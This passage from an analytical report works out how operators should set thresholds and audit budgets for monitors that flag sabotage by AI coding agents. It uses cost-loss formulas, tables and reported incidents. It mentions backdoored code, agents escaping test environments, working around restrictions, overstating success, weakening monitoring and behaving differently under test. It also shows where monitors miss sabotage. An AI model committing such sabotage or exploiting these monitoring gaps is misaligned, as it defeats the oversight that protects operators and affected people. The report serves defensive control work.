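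*p*(*x*) / [1 − *p*(*x*)] = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × LR(*x*)

The probability *p*(*x*) exceeds *r* exactly when these odds exceed *r*/(1 − *r*). The operator should therefore flag an action when

LR(*x*) > [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × [*r*/(1 − *r*)] = *k*

This is the same *k* that Rousson and Zumbrunn give as the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point.

In the running example, *k* is 10, and the likelihood ratio in the bell-curve model reaches 10 at a score of about 2.15. That threshold flags about 1.6% of actions, catches 57% of the sabotage, and gives a *V* of 0.41. On average, a flagged action has a 1 in 2,750 chance of being sabotage. The least suspicious flagged action has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so its $100 audit averts an expected loss of exactly $100.

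An operator can also apply the rule to measured error rates, without assuming bell curves. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026), in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 score programs for signs of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that produces a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose. They confirmed that 54 of the backdoors written by older models worked. Flagging 1% of honest programs caught 76% of these backdoors, flagging 2% caught 78%, and flagging 5% caught 81%. An operator with a *k* of 10 would not accept the second percentage point of false alarms, because it adds only two points of hits. These numbers are rough, since one backdoor is almost two percentage points of the 54, and the thresholds were set using 99 honest programs, so 1% is a single program.

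### What one more audit is worth

Suppose the team in the running example can audit only 0.1% of actions, or 1,000 in a million. It then has to raise the threshold to a score of about 3.09. The table shows the results at this budget and several others, assuming the team always uses its whole budget.

| Share audited | Sabotage caught | Loss averted by the last audit | Net gain from the last audit | *V* |
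|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8% | $3,800 | $3,700 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 22% | $884 | $784 | 0.21 |
| 0.5% | 40% | $267 | $167 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 50% | $150 | $50 | 0.40 |
| 1.6% | 57% | $100 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 75% | $31 | −$69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 85% | $13 | −$87 | −0.15 |

At 0.1%, the hit rate is 22% and *V* is about half of what it would be without a limit. The least suspicious action audited has a likelihood ratio of about 88, so auditing it averts about $884 in losses and costs $100. The net gain from one more audit, which economists call the shadow price of an audit, is therefore about $784.

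The limit has the same effect on the threshold as a price rise. If audits cost $884 each and the team could do as many as it liked, it would choose the same 1,000 actions. In general, the operator should audit an action when

*p*(*x*) > (*C* + shadow price) / *L*

and the shadow price is zero if the team has capacity to spare.

The shadow price applies only to the next audit, and it falls as the team grows. Going from 1,000 audits to 2,000 would avert about $680,000 in further losses for $100,000. That is well worth the cost, but it is less than the $784,000 you'd get by applying the $784 shadow price to all 1,000 extra audits. Removing the limit would save a net $2 million or so, but the team would use almost 15,000 more audits, so the average net gain is only about $136 per audit.

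Health economists have calculated the equivalent of the $2 million figure for hospitals. In *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations*, Wright, Newman and Payne (2021) estimated how much of the net benefit of a genetic test, used in England to show which lung cancer patients should get a particular drug, was lost to three obstacles. They treated each loss as the potential value of removing the obstacle. Together the obstacles cost the health service £5.3 million a year, or 83% of the test's total net benefit. Confusion about how laboratories would get paid for the test accounted for £4.9 million, and using local rather than central laboratories accounted for less than £8,000. An operator whose monitor performs worse than expected should also list the obstacles and estimate the loss from each, because there may be a cheaper way to relieve a shortage of audits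 than hiring more auditors. If auditors spend half of each audit finding the right logs, a better search tool could double the number of audits.

### Why a tight budget needs fewer estimates

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved the underlying mathematical problem for tests of scientific hypotheses. They looked for rules of behaviour that would not be wrong too often in the long run, and did not expect a test to show whether any particular hypothesis was true. Any such rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. They compared the choice between these errors to Laplace's question of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction, where the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine. They wrote that striking the balance "must be left to the investigator". Once the investigator has set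 a limit on the chance of one error, the mathematics can minimise the chance of the other.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the actions with the highest likelihood ratios gives a monitor the highest hit rate of any rule whose false-alarm rate stays within a given limit. If the cutoff is a ratio of 88, for example, every action that only this rule flags has a ratio above 88, and every action that only a rival rule flags has a ratio of 88 or less. The rival therefore gets fewer hits per false alarm on the actions where the two rules differ. If it also raises no more false alarms in total, it can't have a higher hit rate.

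An audit budget limits the total number of flags, including correct ones, but the same argument applies. Actions with higher likelihood ratios are more likely to be sabotage, so replacing any of the top 1,000 with an action from further down the list can only reduce the expected number of hits.

The operator can find the threshold by sorting recent actions by score and counting down from the highest until the audit budget is used up. This doesn't require an estimate of the base rate, because each flag uses one audit whether or not it is correct. It doesn't require an estimate of *L* either, because a larger loss makes every hit more valuable without changing the order of the actions. Similarly, Pramod and colleagues set their thresholds using only harmless conversations, because this fixes the false-alarm rate however common misuse is.

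The lemma applies to likelihood ratios, though, and a monitor's scores may rank actions differently. Suppose a monitor gives most of its 10s to honest agents that report leaked passwords, and most of its 9s to agents that steal them. The team should then audit the 9s first. It can't tell this from the scores alone and needs examples of sabotage, real or staged, to learn how strongly each score indicates sabotage.

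The costs still matter for deciding whether to use the whole budget. At 0.1%, the last audit is worthwhile if 88 × *sL* is more than $100, so *sL*, the average loss from sabotage per action, has to be more than about $1.13. In the running example *sL* is $10, so the operator could have overestimated the base rate by a factor of five and still be right to use every audit. If sabotage were ten times rarer than assumed, the operator should stop after about 840 audits.

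A team with more capacity risks auditing too much. If it could audit 5% of actions in the running example, using the whole budget would catch three-quarters of the sabotage instead of 57%, but *V* would fall from 0.41 to 0.25. At 10%, acting on the monitor would be worse than ignoring it. The team should audit 1.6% of actions and use its remaining capacity for other work.

Managers may object to leaving auditors idle, and sometimes they will be right. If the auditors are on a fixed salary and have nothing else to do, the only cost of another audit is the occasional piece of honest work that an auditor wrongly blocks. The true *C* may then be a few dollars rather than $100, and the budget may be tight after all. Before leaving auditors idle, the operator should check that *C* measures what an extra audit uses up.

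### Comparing a monitor with random audits

Earlier calculations compared the monitor with the cheaper of two fixed policies, auditing nothing and auditing everything. A team that can audit only one action in a thousand can't use the second policy. Without a monitor, the most it can do is audit a random 0.1% of actions, which would catch 0.1% of the sabotage on average.

In the running example, a random audit costs $100 and averts an expected loss of $10, so the right baseline is still to audit nothing. Random audits become worthwhile when *s* is greater than *r*. Suppose each act of sabotage would cost $100 million instead of $1 million, so that a random audit averts an expected loss of $1,000. The table gives the total expense for a million actions, ten of which are sabotage.

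| | *L* = $1 million | *L* = $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, unlimited audits | $10 million (audit nothing) | $100 million (audit everything) |
| Monitor, unlimited audits | $5.9 million | $59 million |
| No monitor, 1,000 audits | $10 million (audit nothing) | $999 million (audit at random) |
| Monitor, 1,000 audits | $7.9 million | $778 million |

When *L* is $1 million, the shortage of auditors halves the monitor's value, from $4.1 million to $2.1 million, because the team can't follow up many of the useful flags. When *L* is $100 million, the same shortage raises the monitor's value about fivefold, from $41 million to $221 million, because a team limited to 1,000 audits has no good substitute for the monitor, whereas a team with unlimited auditors could audit everything instead.

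A team that ignored its audit budget could easily reject this monitor. At the threshold that flags 0.1% of actions, the formula for *V* gives −6.8 because it compares the monitor with auditing everything, which the team cannot do.

The contrast is even sharper for the detector that Ulvila and Gaffney imagined, which catches 30% of attacks, never raises a false alarm and gives no information about the other 70%. If *L* is $100 million, the average unflagged action still has an expected loss of $700, so an operator with enough auditors would check every action and gain nothing from the detector. An operator limited to 1,000 audits would use it to find three of the ten acts of sabotage and avert $300 million in losses.

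If a monitor and a random draw use the same number of audits, the audit costs cancel and the monitor's advantage per action is

(*H* − *b*) × *sL*

where *b* is the share of actions audited. This is a useful figure for comparing monitors, because for a given budget only *H* differs between them. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* makes this kind of comparison for two models that predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The models had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.73. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either, but the better model identified many more of those who would have returned, and the expected savings were significantly higher.

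When the audit budget is tight, AUROC is not always a reliable way to choose between monitors. In the bell-curve example with equally spread scores, the monitor catches 22% of sabotage at a budget of 0.1%. A monitor with more tightly bunched sabotage scores has the same AUROC, 0.95, but catches only 6%. At a budget of 10%, both catch 85%. An operator choosing between monitors should ask for the hit rate at the share of actions the team can audit.

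The operator with the $778 million expense is still in a very bad position, despite saving $221 million. The last audit averts $88,400 for $100, so almost any way of getting more auditors would pay for itself. If that is impossible, the operator should ask whether to run the agent at all, because each action has an expected loss of about $780 even with the monitor, and few commands are worth that much.

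### Realized net benefit in hospitals

Ordinary net benefit counts every patient a medical model correctly flags, including those the hospital has no room to treat. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for the "realized net benefit", which is what remains after allowing for limited resources. Its four case studies use a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. An absolute constraint, such as having only three beds available, reduces the realized net benefit. The hospital can recover some of it if it can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, which the paper calls a relative constraint. But filling a converted bed unnecessarily does more harm, so the penalty for a false positive is higher. Taking the constraint into account changes the best way to allocate the beds.

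In the running example, the realized net benefit at a budget of 0.1% is about half of the ordinary net benefit at the best threshold. The equivalent of converting surgical beds might be borrowing engineers from other projects at $400 per audit. The regular auditors would take the 1,000 most suspicious actions, and the engineers would continue down the list until the chance of sabotage fell to $400 / $1 million, or 1 in 2,500. This adds about 2,000 audits and raises the hit rate from 22% to 34%. After paying for the audits, the operator saves about $2.5 million in total, compared with $2.1 million under the hard limit and $4.1 million with unlimited $100 audits. Borrowing the engineers is worthwhile even at four times the usual price, but it recovers less than a fifth of the savings lost to the limit.

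Singh and colleagues emphasise that an organisation can do this calculation before anyone acts on the model. It may find that the constraint leaves too little benefit to justify the project, or that it needs something like the converted beds. An AI company could run the same calculation on a monitor's scores for past actions.

### Deciding what to audit first

So far, every action has had the same *L* and every audit has taken the same time. If the losses differ, the operator should rank actions by the probability of sabotage times the loss. Suppose one command has a 1 in 100 chance of being sabotage that would cost $50,000, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sabotage that would cost $1 million. The expected losses are $500 and $1,000, so the operator should audit the second command first, even though it is a tenth as likely to be sabotage.

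*A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves that a list like this is also optimal when nobody knows how much capacity there will be. One of its examples is a bank whose fraud investigators can look at only a few transactions a day. They are more likely to reach a case the higher it is on the list. Swapping two cases would move the more valuable one to a place they are less likely to reach, which can't increase the expected payoff. The investigators can therefore start at the top and work down until time runs out. The paper's formulation gives every task a place on the list, however poor, so auditors should also stop when the next audit would avert less loss than it costs.

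Vanderschueren and colleagues go further and train the model to get the top of the ranking right, rather than to estimate every probability accurately. They argue that ordinary training gives as much weight to cases nobody will investigate as to those somebody will. Their method gave higher expected profits than standard classification across a variety of applications. For a monitor, this could help most when the team can check only one action in a thousand. But a monitor trained only to rank would not provide the probabilities an operator needs to calculate a shadow price or decide when to stop.

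Medical statisticians have studied a related problem, in which only a fixed share of patients can get a treatment. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (2024) credits Luedtke and van der Laan with finding the best rule for that case in 2016. It then considers policies that use a measure of how much each person could benefit to choose both whom to treat and which treatment to give them. An operator who can respond in several ways, such as blocking a command or asking a second auditor, must likewise choose both which cases to respond to and how.

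**Audits of different lengths.** When auditors' time is the limit, the operator should rank actions by net gain per hour:

(*pL* − *C*) / time

Suppose auditors cost $200 an hour and a typical command takes half an hour to check, so each check costs the usual $100. Reviewing a large code change takes three hours, costs $600 and averts an expected loss of $3,000, for a net gain of $2,400, or $800 an hour. Checking a command that averts an expected loss of $884 gains $784, or $1,568 an hour. In those three hours, an auditor could instead check six such commands and gain about $4,700. Ranking audits by net gain per hour works well if each audit is short compared with the working day. If only two hours are left, the team may have to skip a long audit near the top of the ranking and take shorter ones from further down.

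When a monitor scores actions on a short scale, more actions can tie at the same score than the team can check. Suppose 0.2% of honest actions and 30% of sabotage get the top score, as in an earlier example, but the budget is 0.1%. By Pramod and colleagues' definition, this monitor has no operating point within the budget, because any threshold that flags something flags at least twice as much as the team can audit. The operator can still audit a random half of the tied actions, which would catch about 15% of the sabotage. Debsarkar and Nahata do this in their evaluation, where the monitor gives whole-number scores. They flag every program above the threshold and a random share of those exactly at it, set so that they reach the target rate on average.

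Choosing among tied cases at random keeps the number of flags within the audit budget but doesn't make the flags more accurate. Both error rates fall by half, so the ratio between them stays at about 150. Ties should therefore be broken at random only after trying to separate them with more information.

When several monitors send cases to the same auditors, the budget should cover all of those cases together, not each monitor separately. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, combines seven detectors. It reports that giving each detector its own false-alarm budget of 10% would send 47% of cases for review, close to the 52% expected if the detectors were independent. It therefore sets one threshold on the combined score. For operators who also have to decide which monitors to run, *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*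 gives an algorithm that divides a budget between running monitors and responding to what they find.

### Busy days and quiet days

A budget of 1,000 audits per million actions may in practice be a limit of ten audits a day. Suppose the million actions arrive over 100 days, with 5,000 actions on each of 50 quiet days and 15,000 on each of 50 busy days. A fixed threshold that flags 0.1% of actions produces about five flags on a quiet day and 15 on a busy one. If the auditors take flags in order of arrival and drop any left at the end of the day, they catch about 16.5% of the sabotage. If they instead audit the ten highest-scoring actions each day, they catch about 21%, close to the 22% they would catch if they could move working hours from quiet days to busy ones.

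Ranking by day therefore recovers most of the loss, but the auditors have to wait until the day is over to know which ten actions were the most suspicious. That is too late to stop a command that copies customer records, unless the system holds the command until someone has checked it. A practical compromise is to start each day with the threshold expected to fill the auditors' time, then raise it if the queue gets too long or lower it if they run out of work.

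*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulates limits on how many patients doctors in a Stanford Hospital department can talk to each day. A model predicts which patients will die within a year, so that doctors can offer them a conversation about the care they want. The department admitted an average of 9.4 patients a day, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The researchers simulated 5,000 days by drawing from 178 real admissions that an experienced nurse had assessed. With time for only one conversation a day, doctors achieved just under half of the benefit they would have had with no limit. Each further conversation added less, and a limit of five made very little difference, because few days had four or more suitable patients.

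Those results are too optimistic to apply directly to AI monitors. Jung and colleagues counted only correctly flagged patients toward the limit, so a false alarm never took a place from somebody who needed the conversation. About 29% of the 178 patients were suitable, so this may not have mattered much. But in the running example, more than 99% of flagged actions are honest, so false alarms would take nearly all the audit places.

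Whatever the department's starting capacity, a follow-up service that reached half of the missed patients after discharge helped more than one additional conversation a day in the hospital. With a limit of three conversations a day, some refusals and some patients leaving too early, the department achieved about 66% of the possible benefit. The follow-up service raised this to 76%.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be to audit a busy day's overflow later. A late audit can't undo a leak, but it can still lead the operator to halt a model that commits sabotage.

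The operator can also reduce the flow of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends defining the largest load that each reviewer can sustain at each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that load, the system should slow the agents down, pause the least important ones or bring in more reviewers. It also recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch. These checks matter because a team that gets through twice as many cases by skimming them also reduces *L*, and may gain nothing.

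### Capacity or cost?

Pramod and colleagues write that in practice review capacity, rather than a precision target, determines the operating point. Companies probably do behave this way, and there are good reasons to adopt it as a policy. The number of reviewers is much easier to know than the base rate, and when the budget is clearly tight, the base rate wouldn't change the threshold anyway.

But someone chose the size of the team, and that choice implies a view about costs even if nobody stated it. In the running example, stopping at 0.1% would be optimal without an audit limit if an act of sabotage cost about $113,000. An operator who believes it costs $1 million and is content with 1,000 audits is inconsistent. The budget may date from a time when the agents did less. Calculating the implied loss is a quick way to check for this kind of mismatch, and people who can't put a price on sabotage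 may still be able to say whether $113,000 is too low.

Costs are a poor guide to the threshold when the estimates are bad, particularly when they are too high. Suppose the operator in the running example thinks *L* is $5 million when it is really $1 million. The cost rule then flags about 7% of actions, and *V* falls from 0.41 to 0.09. With a limit of 2% on audits, the same mistake would leave *V* at about 0.41. Setting the limit somewhat above the best estimate of what is needed therefore protects against overestimating *L*.

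The operator should use both approaches, because capacity determines today's threshold if the team is too small, and costs determine how large the team should be. If the team is already large enough, costs should determine the threshold too. The cost estimates therefore matter more over a year than on any given day, since a company needs time to hire auditors, train them or build better tools.

### A procedure

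1. Decide what counts as one case, and estimate *C*, *L* and a plausible range for *s*. Include in *C* only what an extra audit really uses up, and in *L* only the loss that an audit would avert.
2. Count how many careful audits the team can do in a day, and divide by the number of actions to get *b*. Count flags from all monitors together.
3. Set aside a few audits for actions chosen at random, which may catch sabotage that the monitor can't see. In the running example, using 100 of the 1,000 audits this way would let through about $90,000 more in expected losses.
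4. Use test cases to estimate the likelihood ratio at each score. If a higher score doesn't always mean a higher ratio, put the scores in the order of their ratios.
5. Find the cost threshold, where the likelihood ratio equals *k*. Then sort recent actions and find the budget threshold, above which the flags just use up the available audits.
6. Use whichever threshold is stricter. If it is the cost threshold, leave the remaining audits unused.
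7. If it is the budget threshold, calculate the shadow price. Compare it with the extra cost of hiring auditors, borrowing staff or slowing the agents down.
8. Compare the total expense with that of auditing nothing and of spending the same budget on random audits. If the monitor doesn't beat both, stop acting on its flags.
9. Each day, rank the flagged actions by net gain per hour of audit time and work down the list. Break ties at random, and stop when the next audit would avert less than it costs.
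10. Repeat the calculation when the team, the agents' workload or the estimated costs change.

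## How are the base rate and the costs estimated?

An operator can measure part of *C* by timing its auditors. *L* is harder to estimate because it depends on harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. The base rate is even harder to estimate, and it matters as much as *L*. If sabotage is ten times rarer than expected, audits lose as much value as they would if each act did a tenth of the expected damage.

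### What deployed monitors have found

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. The monitoring covered tens of millions of trajectories, each a record of an agent's work on one task. It produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour.

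Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also filters its alerts before people see them. Researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week by hand, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document.

Anthropic ran a much larger search after the discovery that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. Because the search targeted unexpected internet access, the result has little bearing on sabotage that doesn't need the internet.

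People already use clean records as evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### How much does a clean record prove?

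Suppose an operator checks *N* cases perfectly and finds no sabotage. If the true rate were *s*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *s*)ᴺ, which is close to exp(−*sN*). That chance falls to 5% when *sN* is about 3, so with 95% confidence

*s* < 3/*N*

No monitor is perfect. If it catches only a share *H* of sabotage, the expected number of catches is *sHN*, and the limit becomes

*s* < 3/(*NH*)

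*H* has to cover the whole chain of checks here. An act of sabotage enters the count only if the monitor flags it, any later filter keeps it and a reviewer recognises it. For a clean record of 20 million trajectories, a cautious reading of "tens of millions", the limits are:

| Share of sabotage that the whole chain catches | Upper limit on the base rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 6.7 million trajectories |
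| 50% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 670,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 67,000 |

The running example assumes one act of sabotage per 100,000 actions, which these limits suggest is pessimistic for present-day coding agents. At 50 actions per trajectory, 20 million trajectories would contain 10,000 such acts, and a chain that caught only 0.03% of them would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one.

But the limits are too loose to determine how many audits an operator needs. In the bell-curve model, a threshold strict enough to give 1,000 alerts in 20 million trajectories catches about 6% of sabotage, so a clean record would put the base rate below about 1 in 400,000 trajectories. That record is compatible with a base rate at this limit or at a twentieth of it. With *L* at $1 million and audits at $100, the operator should carry out about 60,000 audits at the higher rate and fewer than 600 at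 the lower one.

A bigger difficulty is that *H* is unknown for kinds of sabotage nobody has seen. Operators can estimate *H* from staged examples, or from real incidents discovered in some other way. Anthropic's search found all four incidents that the company already knew about. If those four were a fair sample, a search with a hit rate below 47% would have had less than a 5% chance of finding them all. This is a useful check on the search, but only for incidents like those four. For sabotage that looks like ordinary work, *H* could be close to zero, which would make the limit too high to be useful.

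METR's argument is strongest where *H* is naturally high. A major incident involving a public model would probably come to light even if no monitor flagged it, so weeks without a known incident are good evidence that such incidents are rare. Weeks without a reported flaw are much weaker evidence that models rarely leave subtle flaws in people's code.

The 3/*N* limit also treats the cases as independent, although millions of trajectories may come from a handful of models. If the question is whether a model is willing to commit sabotage at all, each model is a single trial. Even if an operator knew that none of the five models it had used ever committed sabotage, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such models would, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%. (The 3/*N* approximation fails for such a small *N*.) A long clean record is therefore weak evidence about the next model,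 although it is good evidence about the models that produced it. If monitoring deters sabotage, the record also doesn't show what a model would do without a monitor.

### Can audits measure the base rate?

If reviewers checked 50 flagged trajectories a week for a year and found no sabotage, *N* would be 2,600. The 3/*N* limit would then apply to precision, not the base rate, because every reviewed trajectory had been flagged. Fewer than about 1 in 870 flagged trajectories would be sabotage, assuming that reviewers can recognise it.

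To apply the cost-loss rule, the operator needs to know whether precision is above *r*, which is 1 in 10,000 in the running example. Showing that precision is below that level would take 30,000 audits without a hit, or more than eleven years at 50 audits a week. So when the possible loss is this large, an operator can't conclude that audits are a waste of money just because they have never found anything.

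Audits of randomly chosen actions can put an upper bound on the base rate without an estimate of the monitor's hit rate. But to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 actions are sabotage, auditors would have to check 300,000 random actions and find no sabotage. At $100 each, these audits would cost $30 million, three times the expected loss from sabotage in the running example. The few random audits used to guard against a monitor that misses sabotage therefore can't give a precise value for *s*.

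### Which events belong in the count?

Monitors find a lot of bad behaviour that isn't sabotage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a guide to Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates from the company's monitoring. The model worked around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (individual outputs). Clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each occurred in fewer than 1 in 500,000. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions.

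The base rate and the loss need to describe the same kind of event, or the expected loss can be badly wrong. If 1 in 10,000 actions works around a restriction, and the operator uses the $1 million loss estimated for sabotage, the expected loss is $100 per action, and auditing every action would seem worth the cost. But if a typical workaround does $50 of damage, the expected loss is half a cent per action.

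Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and accessing data behind a paywall. The company says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Such incidents are good reasons to fix the model or its tools, but they shouldn't count toward *s* if *L* is the loss from a serious attack. An operator who wants to catch both these incidents and serious attacks should estimate a probability and a loss for each, and add the expected losses when ranking actions for audit.

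Even serious incidents can be hard to classify. In the seven runs Anthropic investigated, models acted on other people's systems in ways nobody had intended, so the runs count as sabotage in the broad sense used so far. But the company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done. Someone who counts only deliberate, concealed sabotage would record zero events instead of seven. Either definition can work, as long as the hit rate, base rate and loss all refer to the same one.

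### From test results to a base rate

The share of sabotage in a test set is a choice that its designers make. How often a model misbehaves in the tests is a real measurement, but it isn't a base rate either. Anthropic rebuilt one of its cybersecurity incidents as a simulated exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These are the chances of harm once a model is in an unusual situation that somebody built for the purpose. To get a deployment rate, you have to multiply by how often such situations arise:

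base rate = chance of the situation × chance of sabotage in that situation

If one task in a million were like the exercise, a 30% sabotage rate on those tasks would add 3 acts of sabotage per 10 million tasks. The share of tasks like the exercise is usually less certain than the sabotage rate. But the sabotage rate may not carry over to real use, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

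The estimated base rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. The later count of seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mostly because the second set includes much work with no such opportunity for harm. An operator should use a rate from work that resembles its own, and preferably a separate rate for each kind of work.

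Studying ordinary use avoids some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied language-model judges to 8,600 real transcripts, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The judges looked for agents that overstated their success, for instance by declaring unfinished tasks done, and for agents that weakened monitoring or review. A sample of that size can measure common faults well, but if the judges find no cases of a fault, it can only show that the rate is below about 1 in 2,900 transcripts, even if the judges miss nothing.

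### What an audit really costs

The running example sets *C* at $100, the price of half an hour of an auditor's time. If the system holds an action until the audit is over, *C* should also include other costs. The figures here are invented.

| Part of *C* | Assumption | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's time | Half an hour at $200 an hour | $100 |
| Delay | The agent waits two hours, at $20 an hour | $40 |
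| Blocked honest work | Auditors wrongly block 2% of honest actions, each worth $1,000 | $20 |
| Total | | $160 |

With *C* at $160, the best threshold in the bell-curve model flags 0.9% of actions instead of 1.6%, and the hit rate drops from 57% to 49%. The operator could avoid the delay by auditing after the action runs, but that reduces *L*.

The delay does much more harm if the system does more than hold an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that monitors for models trying to get out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each false alarm therefore wastes a whole task and the person's time.

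An auditor who wrongly confirms an alarm can cause larger costs. After its incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. That pause doesn't belong in *C* because it was a response to real events, but a mistaken confirmation could lead to a similar one. If auditors mistook 1 in 10,000 honest actions for sabotage, and each mistake caused a pause that cost $1 million, the average cost of an audit would rise by $100. Getting a second opinion before any pause would remove most of that increase.

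An operator can measure most of these costs within a few weeks of starting to audit. *C* will probably still be uncertain by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about *s* and *L*.

### Why past incidents understate the loss

Losses from sabotage probably have a heavy tail, meaning that a few acts account for most of the damage. Suppose 90% of acts would cost $10,000, 9% would cost $1 million and 1% would cost $90 million. The average loss is then about $1 million, and nine-tenths of it comes from the $90 million acts.

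If an operator estimated *L* by averaging the losses from ten past incidents, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was the $90 million kind. The average would then typically be around $100,000, a tenth of the true figure. Setting the threshold by that estimate would reduce *V* from 0.41 to 0.20 in the running example. To estimate *L* reasonably well, the operator has to list the worst things an agent could do with its access and put a rough probability on each, even if none has ever happened.

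If the distribution of losses has a heavy enough tail, the estimate depends mostly on the largest loss listed. It also depends on whose losses are included. A company can't lose more than it owns, but an agent with access to other people's systems can do them more damage than that. If the company counts only its own losses, it will audit less than the people affected would want.

When losses are small and repairable, an operator can start with a rough threshold, watch what gets through and adjust it. That doesn't work for irreversible damage, such as leaked customer data or a stolen model, because the first mistake may account for most of the loss. It makes sense to start with a lower threshold for actions that could cause such damage and raise it if the audits turn out to be unnecessary.

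### Do auditors miss more when sabotage is rare?

*L* also depends on how often auditors recognise sabotage, and experiments suggest that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

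Professionals show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 100 cases, half of them cancers, into a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a setting where half were cancers, they missed 12%.

Reading an agent's commands differs from searching an image, but an auditor in the running example would see even fewer targets, about one in 2,750 flagged actions. If rarity raised the miss rate from 12% to 30%, *L* would fall by a fifth, which alone would hardly change the best threshold. Still, error rates measured in a study with many sabotaged cases may be lower than those in real work.

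Planting fake sabotage in the queue could help by giving auditors something to find. Suppose the operator in the running example adds one planted case for every twenty real audits, at a cost of about $78,000, and auditors then recognise 80% of sabotage instead of 70%. If each act of sabotage would do $1 million of damage, the improvement averts about $570,000 in losses. The size of the improvement is a guess, but the operator can also use planted cases to measure it. About 80 are enough to estimate a 70% recognition rate to within ten percentage points.

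Auditors can make mistakes even when problems are common. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using for training, but human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An operator could also have a second person check a random sample of dismissed flags, because wrongly dismissed flags count as false alarms and make the monitor look worse than it is.

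### Setting a threshold from a range of estimates

After all this work, an operator may still know *s* and *L* only to within a factor of ten or more. Fortunately, it doesn't need to know them separately. When sabotage is rare, the expected expense per action is very close to

*C* × *F* + *sL* × (1 − *H*)

so *s* and *L* matter only through their product. On a chart of the monitor's value with *s* on one axis and *r* on the other, both on logarithmic scales, the best threshold is the same all along any diagonal where *r*/*s* is constant.

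Suppose that, without audits, a million actions would lead to losses of $1 million, $10 million or $100 million, and that the operator can't tell which. The running example uses $10 million. The table gives the total expense in millions of dollars, assuming no limit on audits. "Regret" is how much higher that expense is than it would be at the best threshold for the true loss.

| Share audited | Loss $1m | Loss $10m | Loss $100m | Average expense | Largest regret |
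|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 75.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 7.9 | 77.7 | 28.8 | 53.3 |
| 1.6% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 44.5 | 17.5 | 20.1 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 11.5 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| All | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the operator should audit about 5% of actions, not the 1.6% that would be best for the middle case. Expense is linear in *sL*, so an operator who cares about average expense needs only the average of *sL*. Here that average is $37 per action, far above the middle case, because the worst case is so large. For the same reason, a best guess in the middle of a wide range is usually too low.

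Averaging *s* and *L* separately and then multiplying the results can also give the wrong answer, because more capable models might be both more willing to commit sabotage and better at it. Suppose there is an even chance that *s* is 1 in a million and *L* is $100,000, or that *s* is 19 in a million and *L* is $1.9 million. The separate averages are 10 in a million and $1 million, as in the running example, and their product is $10. The average of *sL* is about $18.

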